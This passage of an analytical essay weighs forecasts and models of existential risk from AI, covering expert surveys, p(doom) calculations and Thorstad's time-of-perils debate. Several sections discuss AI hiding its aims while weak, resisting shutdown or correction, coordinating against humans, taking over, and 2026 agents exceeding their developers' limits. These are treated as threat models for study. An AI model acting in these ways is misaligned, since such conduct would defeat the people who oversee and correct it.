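Before it set up the panel, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made forecasts and then tried to change one another's minds. It ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The experts gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38%.

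Estimates of such small probabilities depend a lot on how the organisers ask for them. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20. When it asked for odds, and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. Experts and superforecasters are more used to such numbers, so the way the question is asked probably affects them less. Even so, the difference between 0.38% and, say, 0.2% may mean little.

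The institute then brought together 22 people from the two ends of the range to find out why they disagreed. The worried group, all of them experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other. They also looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators such as METR would find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

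So the two groups weren't mainly disagreeing about the next few years. Their answers were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including population collapse and very low well-being as well as extinction. The worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Because this question changed both the period and the harms, the closer answers don't show that the dispute was all about timing. A sceptic could expect AI to make people's lives very bad within a thousand years and still think it very unlikely ever to cause extinction.

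Much of the remaining disagreement came from different starting points, which more facts about current models would not have settled. The sceptics expected change to be gradual, thought that killing every human would be extremely difficult, and wanted strong evidence for something without precedent. The worried group thought that building machines more capable than people is dangerous unless someone can show that it is safe. This is again a choice of reference class, since the sceptics compared AI to past technologies and the worried group compared it to a new dominant species.

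### How accurate were they?

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, but the tournament also included questions with early deadlines. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of these questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The experts and the superforecasters did equally well overall, so this gives no reason to prefer either the 1% forecast or the 6% forecast.

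Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI models reached it in July 2025. The forecasters made their predictions before ChatGPT came out, which partly excuses the error.

Later forecasts of AI's abilities have a mixed record. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was close to the actual result on most of the benchmarks for AI research skills. Its respondents tended to be early in their AI careers and to expect human-level machines by 2040. The expert panel has been slower to adjust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers a late 2025 survey, reports that benchmark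 results outpaced most panel members' near-term expectations.

The same thing happened in spring 2026, while a survey was still open. The institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The best result when the survey began was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Eighteen days later, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the progress the experts expected by December had happened by 8 May.

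The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports how 277 experts answered a question about the Millennium Prize problems in August and September 2025. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, and only one had been solved. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by the end of 2030, and a 60% chance by the end of 2040. About 14 months later, in November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the seven.

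A 60% forecast is consistent with the event happening, but the event came surprisingly early. If the experts' 20% for 2030 is spread evenly over the period, it implies only about a 5% chance in the first 14 months. The implied chance is probably even lower, since anyone who expected AI to improve would have put more of the 20% in the later years.

The proof is also evidence about which experts to believe. A quarter of them had given a probability of 50% or more for 2030, and a quarter had given 10% or less. Somebody who trusted a 50% forecaster and a 10% forecaster equally in 2025 should now trust the first about five times as much, at least about mathematics. Murphy and colleagues set a stricter standard for officially resolving the question. It requires the Clay Mathematics Institute to report the solution, and most of a panel of five mathematicians to agree that AI's contribution was original,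 important and probably impossible without AI.

One question isn't enough to show that the panel underestimates everything. Mathematics suits AI unusually well, and people notice forecasts that proved too slow before they notice those still on course. The Richter scale measures AI's effect on society, which may change slowly regardless of what mathematicians can do. The proof is a good reason to expect AI's abilities to arrive sooner than the panel's median forecast, but a much weaker reason to move probability from level 8 to level 10.

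### The questions that nobody asked

None of the panel's published questions is about whether AI will be the last world-changing technology, and we can't infer the answer from forecasts of how large AI's effect will be. An expert who expects AI's effect to be comparable to electricity's in 2040 might also think that machines will take over all invention in 2070. A technology rated 10 also need not be the last world-changing one. Mowshowitz suggests that superintelligence might deserve an 11, since it could change the future of the universe as well as the Earth's.

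The year 2040 is also very close. If the panel ever agrees that AGI exists, the median expert expects it not to do so until 2050. Anyone predicting in the early 1880s how large electricity's effect would be over the next 14 years should have given it a low score, since American factories still got very little of their power from electric motors in 1899.

A further difficulty is that level names such as "technology of the century" make sense only if invention continues at about its usual pace. If AI fitted a century of progress into each decade, a technology of the century would arrive every ten years, and we could no longer use Silver's rule that larger events are rarer to estimate how long the wait for the next one would be.

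It would be more useful to ask the panel how likely it is that, if AI reaches level 9, some other technology, including any that AI designs, will also reach level 9 in the following hundred years. A high answer would count against completion, but a low answer would be harder to interpret. The respondent might expect that nothing large will be left to invent, that a regime will block new inventions, or that nobody will be left to use them. The institute would have to ask respondents which of these they expect.

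## Getting from the claim to a probability of catastrophe

A technology can threaten humanity's future without being the last one. Nuclear weapons could have destroyed civilisation during the Cold War, yet people went on to invent the internet, gene editing and modern AI. AI could also be the last invention humans need to make and do no harm, if the machines that take over inventing are as docile as Good hoped. So whether AI is last doesn't determine how dangerous it is, although under most readings of "last" it affects some part of the estimated probability of catastrophe.

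Handing invention over to machines removes a check, because some human inventors can notice a fault or refuse to go on. Safety would then depend much more on what the machines are aiming at. Completing the remaining technology quickly would also bring its dangers closer together. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that society would have no time for "slow trial and error", although the arrival of new dangers would also end sooner.

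Lock-in raises existential risk by making mistakes permanent. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of bringing about a terrible world regime. If four out of five such regimes eventually fall and humanity recovers, the existential risk is 2%. If lock-in keeps all of them from falling, the risk is 10%. AI could also be the last world-changing technology because it destroys humanity, but this possibility doesn't help us estimate the risk, because it is the catastrophe whose probability we want to know.

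### A calculation by level

One way to estimate the probability of catastrophe is to group possible futures by the size of AI's effect. For each level, we multiply the chance that AI reaches it by the chance of an existential catastrophe if it does, then add the results. The table does this for Silver's scale, using forecasts for 2040 that the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel made in 2026. The risks in the third column are only illustrations, since nobody asked the panel for them.

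| Level in 2040 | Chance of this level | Assumed risk at this level | Contribution to the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 11% | 50% | 5.5% |
| 9 | 24% | 5% | 1.2% |
| 8 | 35% | 1% | 0.35% |
| 7 or below | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| All levels | 100% | – | About 7% |

Level 10 accounts for more than three quarters of the total. If the risk at level 10 is 10% instead of 50%, the total falls to about 2.7%. Using the superforecasters' levels instead of the experts' lowers the original total only to 5.7%. So two people can agree about how large AI's effect will be and still give very different estimates of the danger.

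The panel's own view of the danger seems closer to the lower figure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid, although that question was about mass deaths, not existential catastrophe.

The calculation also stops at 2040, and AI that is at level 8 then might reach level 10 by 2060. The essay *The Problem* argues that AI won't stay near human level for long, because in board games and protein structure prediction, AI spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before far surpassing them. If half of the futures that get through 2040 safely with AI at level 8 or 9 later reach level 10, and the risk at that level is still 50%, the total risk rises from 7% to about 21%.

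Part of the risk in the top row comes from the definition of level 10, which includes AI taking control from humans, so asking how likely level 10 is to be catastrophic is partly circular. And since any AI that killed everyone would count as a 10, the risk at level 8 is strictly speaking zero. The calculation works only if the levels describe how far AI has changed society before any catastrophe, which isn't what the panel forecast.

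*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the path to catastrophe into steps instead. (People use "p(doom)" for their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similar disaster.) Transformative AI has to arrive, with probability *p*₁, and then AI has to take over, with probability *p*₂. Doom follows if the AI has the wrong aims (*p*₃), or if it has the right aims but won't let people correct it (*p*₄):

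p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

With values of 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%, for example, the result is 8.8%. The formula allows for a takeover that turns out well but counts every future without a takeover as safe, so it leaves out catastrophes such as a pathogen that someone designs with an obedient AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues against putting all the dangers into "one universal risk equation", because misaligned AI, harmful human use, failures inside organisations and competitive pressure can have different causes and need different safeguards. Analysts could still estimate each danger separately and combine the results, provided they didn't count the same catastrophe twice.

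They would also have to check which definition of "catastrophe" each estimate uses. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a group of 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. *New paper*, a forum post about the same survey, explains that a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause, was enough to count as catastrophic. The survey's results sound far worse than the panel's forecasts, but this definition means the two can't be compared directly.

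### Do reassuring arguments only deny level 10?

Mowshowitz claims that most serious arguments for everything turning out fine are arguments that AI won't reach level 10, not that humanity would survive it. He lists more than thirty such arguments, including that AI will run out of data, that it can't be creative, and that intelligence hardly matters because people have already invented everything. The last is the completion reading with AI left out. In the calculation, these arguments lower the 11% but don't change the 50%.

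Someone who relies on them should start to worry if AI turns out to be more capable than expected. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (July 2025), a commentary from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, shows how this can happen. It conceded that nobody had solved the problem of giving AI the right aims, and that building superintelligence before then would be extremely risky. It was reassuring only because superintelligence seemed remote, with "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents could soon do AI research as well as an ordinary technician. The warning still applies, but the reassurance was out of date in less than a year, by which time AI was writing most of Anthropic's code and beating skilled people at speeding up a training program.

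*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) fits the claim less well. It mainly argues that no AI system has improved itself for long without people. But it also argues that models flatter their users too much to look like hostile superintelligences, and that developers have greatly reduced failure rates with ordinary techniques. Those two arguments are about how dangerous capable AI would be, and they are weak. A system that seeks approval may deceive people to get it, and low failure rates in today's models may not carry over to much stronger ones.

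Other popular arguments don't depend on denying level 10. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses three. The first is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, which is a claim about priorities and implies nothing about survival. The second is that the danger comes from familiar human failings, which people can address. The third is that humanity will have several separate chances to intervene before a catastrophe. Either of the last two, if right, would lower the risk at level 10. The paper finds all three inadequate, partly because fixing human failings might require studying extreme risks.

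Much of the recent debate is about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Several critics accept that superintelligence may come but dispute what would happen next. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* calls an AI takeover plausible but rejects the case for putting its probability above 98%. In a blog post named after the book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubts that an AI's goals are independent of its abilities, and suspects that practical bottlenecks would slow an AI that tried to cover the Earth in self-copying machines within days. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether the best-known arguments that AI would resist shutdown support fears of catastrophe.

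So Mowshowitz is wrong if he means that hardly anyone argues for survival at level 10, and nobody has counted how many reassuring arguments are of each kind. A weaker version of his claim holds up better, since the book's critics mostly dispute that doom is nearly certain and few try to show that the risk is small. Aaronson still wants governments to be much more cautious. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is very optimistic about superintelligence but still thinks people need "a healthy dose of paranoia". If these critics persuaded someone to lower the risk at level 10 from 98% to 30%, that person would still get a total risk of nearly 5%.

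Mowshowitz also objects to the argument that a catastrophe needs many steps, one of which is bound to fail. Suppose one route to catastrophe has six steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have. The chance that all six happen is only 26%. But if there are three independent routes like this, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 60%. A sceptic therefore has to find obstacles that block every route, not just one.

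### No second attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares are so confident partly because they think humanity will get only one attempt at superintelligence. Most technologies became safe because people learned from accidents, but if a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to investigate. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to the book, describes the 1967 fire that killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts during a launch rehearsal. Engineers traced the fire to a probable cause, a worn wire near a leaking coolant pipe, and found that the pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin had made it worse. NASA changed the design, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded.

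Developers therefore have to learn how to make AI safe using systems too weak to kill everyone, and those lessons have to hold for systems that could. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) attributes the difficulty to this change in conditions. Lending someone ten dollars won't show whether we can trust them with a billion, because they can work out when stealing would be worthwhile. Similarly, an AI might behave well while it is weak because it knows it is weak.

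A plan to correct mistakes later can fail, because a mistake might disable the means of correction. In 1982, engineers sent a software update to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so they permanently lost contact and couldn't send a fix. A superintelligence that didn't want people to change it would be worse, because it would disable the means of correction on purpose.

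In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that nobody gets to learn from any existential catastrophe, and that this isn't alarming in itself. A sip from a new bottle of water could also kill you, but the water is very unlikely to be poisoned. People sometimes get hard things right the first time by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough, as they did for the Moon landing. Developers can also learn from failures that don't kill everyone, such as when they catch an AI trying to take over.

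Several readers point out in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay that the two sides disagree about whether developers can learn enough from weaker systems. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that they can learn something. If a safety method that works on one generation of AI has a 98% chance of working on the next, a single step looks fairly safe, but ten steps would carry an 18% risk of at least one failure. If the chance is 60%, even one step is reckless. Nobody can measure this chance directly for systems that could kill everyone, so although the lack of a second attempt makes errors more serious, we still don't know how likely they are.

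Events in 2026 give the optimists some support. AI agents went beyond the limits their developers had set, the developers noticed, and in at least one case training stopped. These systems failed visibly while they were still too weak to cause an existential catastrophe. Forecasters expect more such failures. The panel's median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, most likely through cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. The median expert gives only a 5% chance, even if progress is rapid, that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by then, so a smaller disaster will probably come first.

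But an AI that hid its aims successfully would cause no incident, so a record of visible failures can't show that all failures are visible. People also have to understand a warning to use it. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the *Titan* submersible. Its operator, OceanGate, had fitted sensors to the hull. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company recognised this as an emergency, and in June 2023 the submersible imploded, killing everyone aboard.

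Yudkowsky and Soares say AI developers are in a similar position, because they usually retrain a misbehaving model until the problem becomes rare, without finding its cause. They also expect people to learn the wrong lesson from a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might argue that the world quickly needed better AI to defend itself. This seems too pessimistic about governments, which can act even before a disaster. In June 2026 the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, although restricting access to a model is much easier than working out why it misbehaves.

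Carlsmith adds that there may never be a moment when a single AI could take over the world if it tried. People could try to prevent such a moment by keeping the rest of the world, including other AI systems, strong enough to stop any one AI. It would be harder to prevent many AI systems from being able to take over by working together. Yudkowsky thinks the systems would make a deal with each other that left humans out. If he is right, having many AI systems is a weak safeguard, so preventing them from coordinating would be an important part of the defence.

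### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

AI systems might also end human control without any plan to do so. Carlsmith describes a case where many of them seek power separately over a long period, and people fail to correct enough of them in time. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as two separate risks.

In 2025 two papers described gradual paths in detail. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" catastrophes with accumulative ones, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, security threats, surveillance and economic disruption slowly weaken society until it collapses permanently. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe "gradual disempowerment". In this scenario, AI replaces people first as workers and then as economic decision-makers, produces more of the culture, and takes over the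 running of the state. Nobody has to decide to give up control. As institutions depend less on people, they slowly stop serving them.

Mowshowitz thinks competition would cause something similar even if every AI did what its owner wanted. A company that let AI make its decisions would beat one that waited for human managers, and the same would be true of armies and governments. People would hand over control step by step because those who refused would lose.

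Gradual disempowerment doesn't require an intelligence explosion or any other sharp break. It could begin while AI's effect was no larger than electricity's, so a calculation that puts most of the risk at level 10 in 2040 may miss it. Slow adoption isn't a reason to dismiss the risk either, because disempowerment would happen through adoption, one sensible decision at a time.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both papers describe too smooth a decline. They include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it, and they treat people largely as onlookers, though people have historically fought back. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled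 professionals, who may organise more effectively than the Luddites could. The United States, China and the European Union also have very different institutions, so they are unlikely to lose control in the same way at the same time.

Jedlička adds that the mere expectation of superintelligence could cause enough upheaval to redirect or stop AI development before superintelligence arrives. He calls this a "social singularity". The opposite worry is that believing an AI future is inevitable helps to bring it about. Both effects could happen, in different countries.

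His historical examples are weaker than his general point. He concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and the looms and threshing machines spread anyway. Conflict over AI could also be dangerous in itself. But resistance does make it less likely that people will quietly and gradually lose power, as long as they remain able to resist.

Suppose people have a 5% chance each year of reversing the decline. They then have an 87% chance of succeeding within 40 years, and with unlimited time they almost certainly will. Now suppose that their yearly chance halves every ten years, because strikes and protests matter less as machines take over work and policing. The chance of success within 40 years falls to 62%, and in more than a third of cases they never succeed, however long they have. So gradual loss of control gives people many more chances than a sudden takeover,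 but it could still be permanent.

### What "unprecedented" implies

People on both sides of the debate point out that nothing like superintelligence has existed before. Worried writers conclude that humanity's survival so far should not reassure us, while sceptics conclude that there is no evidence of danger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes more modestly that estimates of the probability of catastrophe have no historical data to draw on and no standard method, so they depend on judgements about when AI will arrive, how hard it is to align and how well governments will cope.

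AI's novelty weakens alarming and reassuring comparisons with past cases equally, but a lack of evidence doesn't make the probability of catastrophe 50%. That figure comes from treating "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" as equally likely. If we split "no catastrophe" into survival under human control and survival under benevolent machines, and treat all three outcomes as equally likely, the probability of catastrophe falls to 33% without any new evidence.

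Novelty does give the worried side some support. First versions of complicated machines often fail, which is a reason to doubt a company's safety plan if it depends on an untested method working the first time. But a failed safety method leads to catastrophe only if the resulting system would do something catastrophic and nobody could stop it, and both of those conditions need their own evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes a similar point about research on present systems, which can show that a particular kind of failure happens but can't establish a probability of extinction.

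A lack of precedent should therefore make people less confident in both very low and very high estimates. It matters less for misuse, where analysts have past cases to study, than for whether machines far more capable than people would keep accepting correction. The 50% assumed for level 10 depends largely on whether they would.

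## Valuing the prevention of an AI catastrophe

How much effort people should put into preventing an AI catastrophe depends on how likely it is and how much humanity would lose. Bostrom and others argue that even a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth more than almost any other good deed, because far more people could live in the future than are alive today. But surviving AI secures that future only if nothing else destroys humanity soon afterwards. Preventing an AI catastrophe might secure a million years of human life if AI is the last great danger, but only a few centuries if equally dangerous technologies follow.

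The last great danger need not be the last world-changing technology, since later inventions could transform society safely.

### If the risk never falls

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), by the philosopher David Thorstad, examines these stakes with a simple model that he credits to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. The model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value *v* and carries the same existential risk *r*, and that every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value follows it. Thorstad developed the argument further in *High risk, low reward* (2023).

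Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*, this century and the next with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. If a century counts only when humanity survives it, the expected value of the future is

*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

If people remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leave the risk in later centuries unchanged, the chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for later centuries, a total of *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*.

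So removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century, and removing all of it is worth only one century, whether the risk is 20% or 2% per century. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it also shortens the future that is saved, and the two effects cancel out.

Thorstad uses this result against people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Reducing the risk by a given number of percentage points is in fact less valuable when the risk is higher. Removing a tenth of a percentage point gains 0.5*v* if the risk is 0.2% a century, but only 0.005*v* if it is 20%.

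The result changes less than one might expect if later centuries are worth more than this one. Suppose value grows in proportion to the number of centuries, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first. Removing 10% of a 20% risk then gains 0.5*v*. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the gain is 4.5*v*. If it grows with the cube, as it might for a civilisation spreading through space in every direction, the gain is 60.5*v*. With a risk of 0.2%, the three gains would be 50*v*, 49,950*v* and about 75 million *v*. Assuming that value will grow quickly can therefore make the stakes enormous, but mainly for people who think the risk is low.

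### If the risk falls after AI

Suppose instead that the risk is *r* this century and *q* in every later one. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk still raises the chance of surviving the century by *fr*, but survival is now worth *v*/*q*, so the gain becomes *frv*/*q*. The table uses *r* = 20% and *f* = 10%, which makes survival two percentage points more likely.

| Later centuries | Risk in each (*q*) | Value of surviving this century | Gain |
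| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk never falls | 20% | 5*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Later technologies keep it at 5% | 5% | 20*v* | 0.4*v* |
| AI was the last great danger | 0.01% | 10,000*v* | 200*v* |

The same precaution is worth 2,000 times as much in the last row as in the first, although AI is equally dangerous in both. So two people who agree about everything that could happen this century can still disagree enormously about how much the precaution is worth.

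The last row requires the total risk to be about as low as the natural risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and the like, which Ord puts at about 0.01% a century. The risk from human activity would have to fall almost to zero and stay there for a million years on average.

The time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives a short period. Sagan imagined civilisations on many planets discovering how to destroy themselves. Some set limits in time to survive, and the others perish.

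The period has to be short as well as survivable. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first person has a 64% chance of living to Monday and should work hard to improve those odds. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left. The next table shows how the gain shrinks if the 20% risk lasts for more than one century.

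| Centuries at 20% risk | 1% risk afterwards | 0.1% risk afterwards | 0.01% risk afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2*v* | 20*v* | 200*v* |
| 2 | 1.6*v* | 16*v* | 160*v* |
| 5 | 0.9*v* | 8.3*v* | 82*v* |
| 10 | 0.4*v* | 2.8*v* | 27*v* |
| 20 | 0.1*v* | 0.4*v* | 3*v* |
| 50 | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

### The premises

Many people who worry about AI expect aligned AI to end the time of perils. In a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, David Bernard lists 18 premises that may be needed to support both this version of the hypothesis and the claim that reducing risk is overwhelmingly valuable.

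| Subject | Premises |
| --- | --- |
| Risk is high now | 1. People can build AI that plans and understands its situation, at a cost they can afford. 2. They have strong incentives to deploy it. 3. Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI. 4. Someone deploys misaligned AI, and it seeks power. 5. Some of these systems permanently disempower humanity. 6. Other dangers are serious, but don't make extinction certain before aligned AI arrives. |
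| Aligned AI ends the danger | 7. It is capable enough to deal with the other existential risks. 8. It also removes the risk from misaligned AI. 9. It stays aligned indefinitely. 10. Bad actors never control AI that follows its developers' intentions. 11. No unknown danger appears that people and AI fail to deal with. |
| The future is large and good | 12. Aligned AI produces a great deal of value, for example by settling space. 13. The lives of humans or their descendants are good. 14. Animals' lives are not too bad. 15. Digital minds matter morally, and their lives are not too bad. 16. Humanity does not meet aliens. |
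| Morality | 17. The value of the future is the sum of the value in it, so more good lives make it better. 18. Future lives count almost as much as present ones. |

Bernard doesn't defend a probability for any single premise, but he thinks it reasonable to give a low probability to all of them being true. If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, the conclusion would be 0.56% likely if each premise had a 75% chance of being true, and about 0.0004% likely if each had a 50% chance.

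He offers these figures only as an illustration, and they are probably too low. The premises are linked, because AI that could deal with every other danger would probably also be good at stopping misaligned AI. They also affect different parts of the formula. The first six affect *r*, and someone who puts this century's risk at 20%, mostly because of AI, has already taken them into account. Premises 7 to 11 determine *q*, and at 75% each, they would have a 24% chance of all being true. Premises 12 and 15 matter mainly for claims about astronomical numbers of people, whereas a gain of 200*v* requires only that later centuries be about as good as this one.

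The premises about *q* are still very demanding. Together they require AI that stops every dangerous rival, never changes its aims and never falls into the wrong hands. This would be close to a permanent world order, so the most valuable version of the hypothesis needs the same stability that makes lock-in frightening. Bernard asks what freedoms people might have to give up for that protection, and when the loss would become unacceptable.

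### Thorstad's objections

According to Thorstad, people who think risk is high argue that new technology has made humanity able to destroy itself. Future technology will probably be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall needs to explain why people will soon get much better at managing dangerous technologies. Thorstad examines three explanations.

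The first is that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a drop in risk of several orders of magnitude. For example, decision-makers in a country with 5% of the world's population mainly consider their own people. In a united world, they would be responsible for at most 20 times as many people. That might make them take existential risk 20 times as seriously, but the drop from 20% to 0.01% is 2,000-fold.

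The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner explains this more precisely with a model in which consumption increases existential risk and spending on safety reduces it. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Risk then rises for a while before falling towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but objects that the largest risks come from technology, not consumption. Technology meant for safety can also be dangerous, since a system that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the expense to others.

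The third explanation is that settling space would prevent any single disaster from killing everyone. This would help against asteroids, but Ord estimates the total existential risk this century at one in six, with almost none of it from natural causes. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from a superintelligence able to take over the Earth. Colonies around other stars would be safer, but they are probably millennia away.

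He leaves out the explanation most relevant to AI. He says in a footnote that AI might end the danger by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks, but that the question is too difficult to settle in one paper. Readers of a summary by Harris objected that this explanation is the main reason people believe the hypothesis. One commenter defended the omission, saying the paper had still shown that the case for astronomical stakes depends on the time of perils, which many people had missed.

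Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* partly fills the gap. He doubts that AI will improve itself rapidly, partly because of diminishing returns and bottlenecks and because intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Exponential growth in computing brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. If AI improves slowly, a single system is less likely to get far enough ahead of the others to dominate the world.

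This would make a hostile takeover less likely, which lowers *r*, and make it less likely that a benevolent system could protect everyone, which raises *q*. Both changes reduce the gain from preventing an AI catastrophe.

But progress in chess looks linear only on some scales, and METR's findings at Anthropic are some evidence of acceleration. AI that improved slowly might still end the danger eventually. Each extra century of delay at 20% risk would cut the gain by about a fifth, but the gain could remain large.

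### Whether a small chance is enough

The most direct reply to Thorstad is that the hypothesis doesn't have to be probable to matter. In *Rule high stakes in, not out*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, even if there is a 99% chance that the stakes are low. Thorstad called the hypothesis "probably false" in 2022, and in the later version of his paper he calls the arguments for it inconclusive. Chappell says neither verdict is enough to dismiss the hypothesis.

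The numbers support him up to a point. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% after this century, and otherwise it stays at 20%. The expected gain from removing a tenth of this century's risk is then 1% of 200*v* plus 99% of 0.1*v*, or about 2.1*v*, which is 21 times the gain without the hypothesis. The expected gain drops to 0.3*v* if the chance is 0.1%, and to 0.12*v* if it is 1 in 10,000, at which point the hypothesis hardly matters.

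Thorstad (2025) answered in *Epistemics (Part 10)* that people should not assign even a 1% chance to a strong claim without a substantial argument. The versions of the hypothesis that make the future most valuable combine four claims: risk is now 10–20% a century, will fall within a few centuries, will fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, and will then stay low for perhaps a million or a billion years. He thinks it isn't obvious that all four together deserve a probability anywhere near 1%, or even 1 in 100,000.

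He also points out that anyone can invent a high-stakes possibility, such as everyone in the future being tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. Chappell replied in the comments that this is nowhere near as credible as the time of perils, and that his essay was meant to explain how expected value works, not to establish the 1%. But a stable tyranny is a more serious example than the carols. If one in four long, safe futures were as bad as the others were good, the bad quarter would cancel out a good quarter, and the gain would fall from 200*v* to 100*v*.

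Thorstad's other answer is that the estimated value shrinks sharply when people repeat the move. Someone might use a 1% chance to answer doubts about the time of perils, another 1% for doubts about how many people will live in the future, and a third for doubts about the moral theory. If the three are independent, the combined chance is one in a million, and 200*v* becomes 0.0002*v*. Believers can restore the result by assuming an even larger future. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, for example, gives a 0.01% chance to a future of 10⁵² happy people. But then the decision rests on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, and many people think decisions shouldn't be made that way.

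One commenter suggested that the real dispute is whether the hypothesis deserves a probability below about 1 in 10,000, which is roughly where it stops mattering in the calculation above. Thorstad's papers don't seem to justify a figure that low. They show that several arguments for the hypothesis are weak, but not that it is almost certainly false. His demand for better arguments is most persuasive against the extreme versions. A fall to 0.1% is easier to believe than a fall to 0.01%, and it would still make the gain 20*v*.

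The risk could also fall gradually. A reader of Chappell's essay noticed that a slow decline is enough to make the expected future infinite, and so withdrew an objection that believing in a very long future means being absurdly sure of surviving each later century. Suppose the risk is 1 in 5 this century, 1 in 6 in the next, 1 in 7 in the one after, and so on, reaching 1% in the 96th century. The expected number of centuries is then infinite, but the total grows so slowly that, even counting the next million centuries, removing a tenth of this century's risk gains only about 1.2*v*. This is twelve times the result for constant risk, but still far below 200*v*.

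### Dangers that happen only once

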